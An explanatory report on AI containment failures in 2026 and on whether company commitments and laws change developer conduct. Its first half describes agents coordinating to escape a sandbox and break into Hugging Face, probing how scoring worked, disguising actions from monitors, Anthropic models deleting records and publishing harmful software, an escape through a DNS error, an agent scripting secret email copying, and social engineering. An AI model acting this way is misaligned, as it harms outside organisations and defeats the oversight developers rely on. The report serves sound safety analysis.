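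Communication between agents made the sandbox much weaker than a test with a single agent would suggest. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. If 20,000 agents work separately, there is an 86% chance that at least one escapes (1 − 0.9999^20,000), but probably only one or a few do. If they can exchange messages, an agent that finds a way out can share it, and all of them can escape. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, assuming that each would work alone.

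Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents rarely gave up, and they were more likely to join the exchange when OpenAI allowed them more computing effort.

OpenAI says a main cause was the agents' search for ready-made answers. METR concludes from the agents' written reasoning that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. Many agents had already worked out their answers but expected the scorer to check how they had reached them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so breaking into Hugging Face could not have raised the agents' scores.

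Hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that were looking for the scoring rules. OpenAI's plan to reward agents for reporting a broken task, or for stopping safely, could help whether agents are looking for the answers or the scoring rules. It may also build on existing behaviour, since a few agents recognised the attack as unethical and refused to take part.

METR's investigation did not cover the safeguards or OpenAI's planned fixes, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR wants independent investigations to establish whether a developer's countermeasures address the root causes, according to The Decoder, but this one left that judgement to OpenAI.

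### The safeguards that were missing

OpenAI already had monitors that checked a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not this hacking test. OpenAI says the monitors it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the standard instructions and software around its products could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test.

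These results suggest that the main problem was that OpenAI had useful safeguards and did not apply them. But OpenAI improved its monitors after the incident to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in it. Like testing against any fixed list of attacks, testing the monitors on the same incident probably overstates how well they would detect something new. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had stopped the test, which the on-call staff had declined to do in June.

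Monitors also depend on accurate records. In about 7% of the records METR examined, an agent had disguised at least one action as a different one. All the examples METR saw were small trials, and the preparations were visible in the same records. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI's monitors read different logs from the ones METR received.

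By 26 August, OpenAI had removed the package service from the research environment, begun to add separate layers of network isolation, and required chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. After a severe alert, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, because staff no longer need proof of danger before they stop a test. OpenAI also paused some training of models intended for release while it strengthened its security.

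### Configuration errors elsewhere

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during hacking tests. The company had relied on a closed test environment and had told the models that they were in a simulation. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* explains that configuration errors had left routes to the internet open, so the models could get out without breaking through anything.

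Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that real systems then installed. An internal research model got into unrelated accounts before it backed off. In a fourth case, which Anthropic disclosed later, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read a person's private information after trying and failing to end the test.

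Falsely telling a model that it is in a simulation protects nobody, and it can make an open connection more dangerous because the model may be less careful when it believes it is being tested.

Anthropic found the breaches itself, but slowly. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the tests dated back to April, so more than three months may have passed between the earliest error and the disclosure.

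Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, links Anthropic's cases to Irregular, an outside company that provides tests of AI models. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, reports that Meta's agents also got out of a test environment and into a real organisation's systems. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* mentions reports of misbehaviour by Google's models. Using an outside provider creates a risk that nobody checks the network, because the developer and the provider may each assume that the other has done it. If several developers buy tests from one provider, a single wrong setting can also expose all of them.

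### The September escape

OpenAI's August measures were tested in practice on 20 September, when a model in training got out of what the company calls an offline world, a stored copy of part of the web where models can practise browsing without touching live websites. The model escaped through a configuration error in the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones. It contacted a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

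The escape shows that the isolation was still not reliable. In August, OpenAI had said it was building controls so that no single system's failure would give access to the internet. In September, a single configuration error seems to have given that access. Either this training run did not yet have the second layer of protection, or the same error affected both layers. If two layers each fail in one run out of 100 and the failures are independent, they fail together in one run out of 10,000. But if both depend on the same setting, they can fail together in one run out of 100, and the second layer adds no protection.

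The August measures may still have helped, despite the September escape. Without them, there might have been more escapes, or worse ones. The fault was also different from those in July, so the earlier repairs may have held. OpenAI also responded much faster. In the summer, agents used the internet on and off for nearly eight weeks before the company stopped them. In September, the escape and the pause happened on the same day, according to the company. That suggests better detection, although a single quick response could also be luck.

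A fair test of the August measures would compare similar agents making similar escape attempts in the old environment and the new one. For this test, OpenAI could use a copy of the old environment with no connection to the outside world.

### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how, during the pause, the company red-teamed its research environment by having teams of agents using its strongest models try to break out. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of the virtual machines, and a hidden channel for communicating through the computer's hardware. OpenAI fixed or reported these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause.

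The company then reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the same statement, in which OpenAI says that some weaknesses did allow agents to reach the live internet. The claim excludes only routes that were both easy and hidden, so containment still depended on the monitors detecting the use of other routes and on staff reacting in time.

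Outside evidence on the monitors is mixed. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that a pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The review took place earlier in the year, so it can't show how well the monitors work after the repairs.

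OpenAI will keep training its most advanced models without live internet access for now. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes the company as saying that intensive red-teaming is now part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any such training run. OpenAI intends to restore wider internet access once its safeguards justify this, but Engadget notes that it has not explained what safeguards would be sufficient. Without a criterion set in advance, outsiders will find it hard to judge whether OpenAI is restoring access too early.

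According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had concluded by November that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models, and it now monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

That month, OpenAI also disclosed that one of its agents, working outside the test environments, had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspects that training meant to help models resist hidden instructions in the material they read may have caused this. If so, a safeguard created a new kind of misbehaviour that testing only for the original problem would not reveal.

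### The UK AI Security Institute's exercise

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran an exercise that measured how agents behave with few restraints. The agents had access to the live internet, and their classifiers were off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions. Some involved social engineering, which means manipulating people to get information or access. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

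About 8% of the runs included an unauthorised action, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15%. The split between the two models is harder to interpret because the 19 actions happened in only 10 runs, so a few unusual runs may account for most of one model's 17.

The 8% measures the models' behavior without product safeguards, so it belongs to the uplift model's no-safeguards case. A customer's agent normally works behind classifiers, permission checks and instructions to stay within its task. If these reduced such actions as much as OpenAI's product safeguards did in its own test, the 8% would fall to less than 0.1%. But OpenAI's test was different, and Anthropic's model took most of the actions in the Institute's exercise, so 0.1% isn't a reliable estimate either.

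The exercise may be a better guide to what happens inside the companies, because OpenAI's agents also had their classifiers off when they broke into Hugging Face. In such tests, protection comes mostly from the model's own conduct and the sandbox.

### Comparing the faults

| Case | Protection | What defeated it | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to July | Sandbox with a shared package service | Unknown flaws, and agents working together | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
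| Anthropic, disclosed 30 July | Closed test network | Configuration errors | Anthropic, possibly months later |
| OpenAI, September | Offline copy of the web | Configuration error | OpenAI, apparently the same day |

Configuration errors should be the easiest of these faults to prevent. Before each run, a tester can try to reach the internet from inside the environment and cancel the run if the attempt succeeds. This would probably have caught the connections left open in Anthropic's cases. It could miss a gap like the one in September, because the tester has to think of the right route to try. Testers can't check for unknown flaws this way, so the other layers and the monitoring have to limit the damage when an agent finds one.

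In each case, the developer also assumed that the environment matched its description, in which the agents were isolated, the target was fictional, or the web was offline. People who believe that an agent cannot reach the outside world have little reason to watch for signs that it has, which helps explain why detection was slow.

Commentators disagree somewhat about whether the environments or the models were mainly at fault. Miner sorts the year's headlines about escaped AI into four kinds of event and says the weak point in three of them was infrastructure. The fourth was a controlled study. TechRadar's author, who works for a security company, also argues that instructions and guardrails cannot make up for weak infrastructure. OpenAI gives more weight to the models, whose training had rewarded cheating and unauthorised communication. The agents that refused to join the attack had the same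 open route as the others, so the agents' conduct made a difference. But a developer can't yet rely on every one of tens of thousands of agents to refuse.

### How often containment fails

These cases don't show how often containment fails, because developers rarely publish the number of runs in which it held. Cross counts five known cases between July and August in disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Five failures would be 1% of 500 test runs, but only 0.001% of 500,000.

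The failure rate also depends on whether agents or environments are counted. The 1,200 agents that exchanged messages were at most 6% of those OpenAI had launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. But all 1,200 used the same service, so counting by environment gives one failure in one environment.

Known cases are also only those that someone noticed, and a company can find many more by looking for them. Since July, OpenAI has searched its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Those incidents may be much less serious than the break-in at Hugging Face, and many may not have involved an escape.

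Counts of public reports have the opposite problem, because they can rise when journalists take more interest. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK research organisation, recorded 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 in March. If both figures cover 30 days, that is about 339 incidents against 315. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in three, even if the incidents were independent and the true rate had not changed. The later period also includes the weeks when the Hugging Face break-in was in the news.

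Developers could make it possible to estimate the failure rate by publishing how many runs they carried out and how many escapes they found. If there were no escapes in 3,000 independent runs, the rate would probably be below 0.1%. But runs that share a network are not independent, since one flaw can affect all of them, so developers would also need to report how many separate environments they used.

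OpenAI would also have to know how many escapes it misses. Its red-team agents could help measure this, because the company knows when they try to get out. If monitors caught 80 of 100 red-team attempts, four detected escapes in ordinary runs would suggest about five in total. That estimate would be too low if real escapes were harder to detect than the red-team attempts.

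## Do company commitments and AI laws change what developers do?

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI promised new controls. Many other AI safeguards began as company promises, and governments have started to turn some of these promises into law. To judge a promise, researchers need to know what the developer committed to, whether it followed through, and whether that reduced any risk. Most of the evidence is about what developers committed to, with very little on whether risk fell.

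### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to have red teams test their models, to protect the models from theft and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point for an indicator only if, by the end of 2024, it had itself published evidence of meeting it.

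The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%). Apple came last with four points (13%), but it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run a copy. They averaged 17%, and 11 scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none met all three indicators.) Companies have good reasons to keep their security secret, so the low score doesn't prove that they protected their models poorly. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the low score on rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34%), since such schemes only work if people know about them.

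The companies did best on marking AI-generated content, scoring 92%, but this is inflated because those that make no images or sound got the points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%. Both scores measure what developers did, not what viewers see. In Indicator's first audit, less than a year later, platforms labelled only a third of AI-generated posts.

The scoring required a lot of judgement. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 76% of them. If both had awarded points at random to 53% of the combinations, they would have agreed about half the time. The whole team discussed the disputed cases, many of which arose from vague wording. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection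 of child sexual exploitation.

A high score also doesn't show that the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which they would probably have advertised anyway. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that joined that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing practices better. Scoring the companies' documents from before July 2023 in the same way would show how much the companies improved afterwards, and AI companies that never signed could serve as a comparison group.

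The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilling them, suit each company's role, and require companies to publish what they have done, perhaps after six months. The White House reached another voluntary agreement with AI companies in September 2026. Outsiders will be able to check whether the companies keep it only if the companies publish what they have done.

### What the safety frameworks promise

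At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents that describe how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The last column of the table shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

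| Area | Median | Best company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **Anthropic, 34%** | **54%** |

The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding and comes from industries with decades of experience. But the last column shows that most companies could triple their score without inventing anything.

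No company had set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Without such a target, nobody can tell whether a published result, such as how long a red team took to break a model, meets the developer's own standard. No company had promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Nine of the 12 companies scored zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet.

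SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, a United Arab Emirates company that came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they scored G42 too generously.

### Why a good document doesn't prove good conduct

A framework's score can be a poor guide to what the company does. Some companies may take precautions they don't describe, and others may ignore what they wrote. For example, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. A company can also get credit for having a danger threshold even if it is so high that a dangerous model could stay below it. And because firm promises earn more points than vague ones, replacing "may" with "will" can raise a score without changing anything else.

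OpenAI had the second-highest score, and its agents still got out of their test environment in 2026. This one case doesn't show that the scores are useless, since companies with worse frameworks might have handled the same situation worse. To find out whether companies with higher scores act more safely, researchers would have to compare the scores with a record of what many companies did.

The study of the White House commitments allows a rough comparison of this kind. Both studies include the same eight companies and rank them in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of about 0.86, where 1 means identical order). Companies that promise more may therefore also do more. But both studies rely on what companies publish, so a company could rank high in both just by publishing a lot.

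Companies can also change their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's framework and two of Google DeepMind's, and found that both companies had weakened some commitments without a clear explanation. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced a specific threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, such as doubling the rate of progress, with the vaguer "substantially accelerating". Either company may have had good reasons, but unless it explains the change, outsiders can't tell whether it was correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment.

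### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that omits this commitment, and it explained the change.

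Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the main reason for not pausing alone. If one developer pauses while others continue with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone".

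Anthropic (2026) also found its own thresholds harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Some protections that more capable models would need, such as security against the most capable states, may also be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

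The argument about competitors depends on how much risk they would add if Anthropic paused. Suppose that Anthropic would add 10 units of risk in a year by continuing to develop its models. If it pauses and less careful competitors take its place, they might add 4 units that would not otherwise have existed. The pause would still reduce total risk by 6 units, and it would increase total risk only if the competitors added more than 10. Nobody has measured either number, and Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet occurred.

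In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund criticise the change but are fairly positive about it overall. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risks. They also think a real pause would have been a credible warning that might have led governments to act, while a report admitting high risk will attract less attention. They worry that competitors will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and they argue that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if the problem is collective action.

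However, they agree that the collective action problem is real, and they prefer an honest revision to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it would have required expensive safeguards or a pause.

The old commitment was weaker than many people thought. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of capability without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. The revision may therefore have changed Anthropic's wording more than its future conduct.

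Under the new policy, Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic can't yet match them. Neither commitment applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor. A promise to pause would have mattered most in that situation, because pausing would hurt the company most then.

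In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July.

### Whether the old policy changed Anthropic's conduct

The policy may be the best available example of a voluntary promise that led to a safeguard. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop the classifiers that red teams later attacked for thousands of hours. In May 2025, the company switched on the stricter set of protections that includes these classifiers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's publication.

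The timing fits this account, but Anthropic is judging its own policy. It also had other reasons to build classifiers, including its reputation and the fear of a disaster involving its models. Internal records of decisions in which Anthropic put the policy ahead of a commercial deadline would be better evidence.

Anthropic reported that in the policy's first year it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse. That may well be true, but a company that broke a law couldn't relax the law itself. In May 2025, the month it switched on the stricter protections, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders.

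The new policy relies more on disclosure. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It must also publish a list of safety goals and assess its own progress towards them. In April it announced that it had achieved two goals, including one to launch several ambitious security research projects. Launching a project is much easier to verify than improving security, but it is a much smaller achievement. The company then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

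The policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Since late April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from Anthropic's board, has also been able to request a review.

### Why developers paused in 2026

Developers stopped some work in 2026, even though the best-known promise to do so was no longer in place. Earlier sections describe the cases in the table, and this section is about what caused them.

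| Case | What happened just before | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | The US government imposed export controls | Government order |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its agents, and the case became public | Incident, publicity or both |
| OpenAI pauses training, tests and tool use, September | An agent escaped the same day | Incident |

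The September case is the clearest because the pause came too soon for news coverage of that escape to have caused it, though the publicity after July may still have made the company act faster. In August, the incident and the publicity came so close together that nobody outside OpenAI can separate their effects.

OpenAI's framework may also have played a part. Stelling and colleagues found that the company had committed to halting development when a model reaches a critical capability level. But an escape shows that a test environment has failed, which is different from a model reaching that level. A framework would deserve the most credit if a company had named a trigger in advance and paused when a model reached it, before anything went wrong.

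Anthropic also withheld Mythos 5 from the general public. Williams and Freund note that the February revision of the policy had removed references to cyber operations. If Anthropic restricted the model mainly because of its hacking abilities, it probably acted on its judgement at the time rather than on its published commitments.

These cases suggest that incidents and governments can stop a developer, at least briefly, which is somewhat reassuring about harms preceded by warning signs.

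### What the new laws require

Governments in Europe and the US have begun to require safety frameworks by law. The EU has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The table draws on accounts by Stelling and colleagues, Williams and Freund, and Anthropic.

| Law | What developers have to do | Data it should produce |
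|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Manage the risks of the most powerful general-purpose models. They can show this by signing a code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a safety framework | Frameworks and safety reports, held by the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework that also covers models used only inside the company, and report on catastrophic risks and incidents | Public frameworks, quarterly risk reports and incident reports |
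| New York's RAISE Act | Write and publish a safety framework | Public frameworks |

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. This makes some voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to write vague ones. A company that says it "may consider" pausing can hardly violate its framework by continuing, unlike one that has promised to pause under defined conditions. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is small for a company like Anthropic, which raised $65 billion in a single funding round, so a public finding that it violated its framework might matter more to it.

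Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its voluntary policy, to meet its legal obligations. Stelling and colleagues graded the voluntary policy instead because it was more comprehensive. If regulators can enforce only the compliance document, a company can weaken its voluntary policy without breaking the law.

California and Illinois have also adopted audit requirements. An audit's value depends on what the auditor checks. Anthropic's policy provides for a yearly outside review of whether the company followed its procedures, but not of whether those procedures kept the risk low. A company could therefore pass such a review even if its safeguards don't work.

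Researchers can use the frameworks to test whether the laws change what companies promise. Stelling and colleagues plan to keep their method the same, so they could grade later versions and compare companies that the laws cover with companies that they don't. A second test involves the six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had promised a framework in Seoul but had not published one when the study appeared. If those covered by a new law publish one and the others don't, the law is probably the reason.

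Checking whether developers follow their frameworks requires inspections or staff who can safely report violations, and checking whether risk falls requires incident data.

### Why reported incidents can rise when a law works

A reporting law should make developers look harder for incidents and disclose more of those they find, as in this invented example:

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
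| Incidents that happen | 40 | 30 |
| Incidents that developers notice | 20 (50%) | 24 (80%) |
| Incidents that developers report | 5 (25% of those noticed) | 18 (75% of those noticed) |

Incidents fall by a quarter, but reports more than triple. A newspaper that counted only reports would conclude that AI had become much more dangerous. Regulators could make the opposite mistake and treat a company that reports nothing as safe, when it may not be looking for incidents.

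The number of very serious incidents is easier to interpret than the total, because such incidents are hard to hide and the count depends less on a company's willingness to report them. Regulators can also track how long developers take to notice an incident and how often they notice it before the victim does, which OpenAI failed to do in July. If developers increasingly notice incidents first, their monitoring is probably improving, whether the total rises or falls.

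A second source can help to estimate how many incidents go unreported. Suppose that journalists and independent researchers find 10 of the 30 incidents that happen after the law, without using the developers' reports, and that 6 of these 10 are among the 18 that developers reported. This suggests that developers report about 60% of incidents, which gives an estimated total of

18 / 0.6 = 30

Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations. The result is very uncertain because there are only ten incidents to compare. The true total could plausibly be from 22, the number of incidents that appear in at least one source, to about 70.

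The method also assumes that outsiders are equally likely to find reported and unreported incidents. In practice, an incident that affects many people is easier for everyone to notice. If 8 of the 10 incidents were in both sources for that reason, the estimate would drop to about 23 and leave out a quarter of the real incidents. The estimate is most likely to miss incidents that stay entirely inside a company, because outsiders have almost no chance of finding them.
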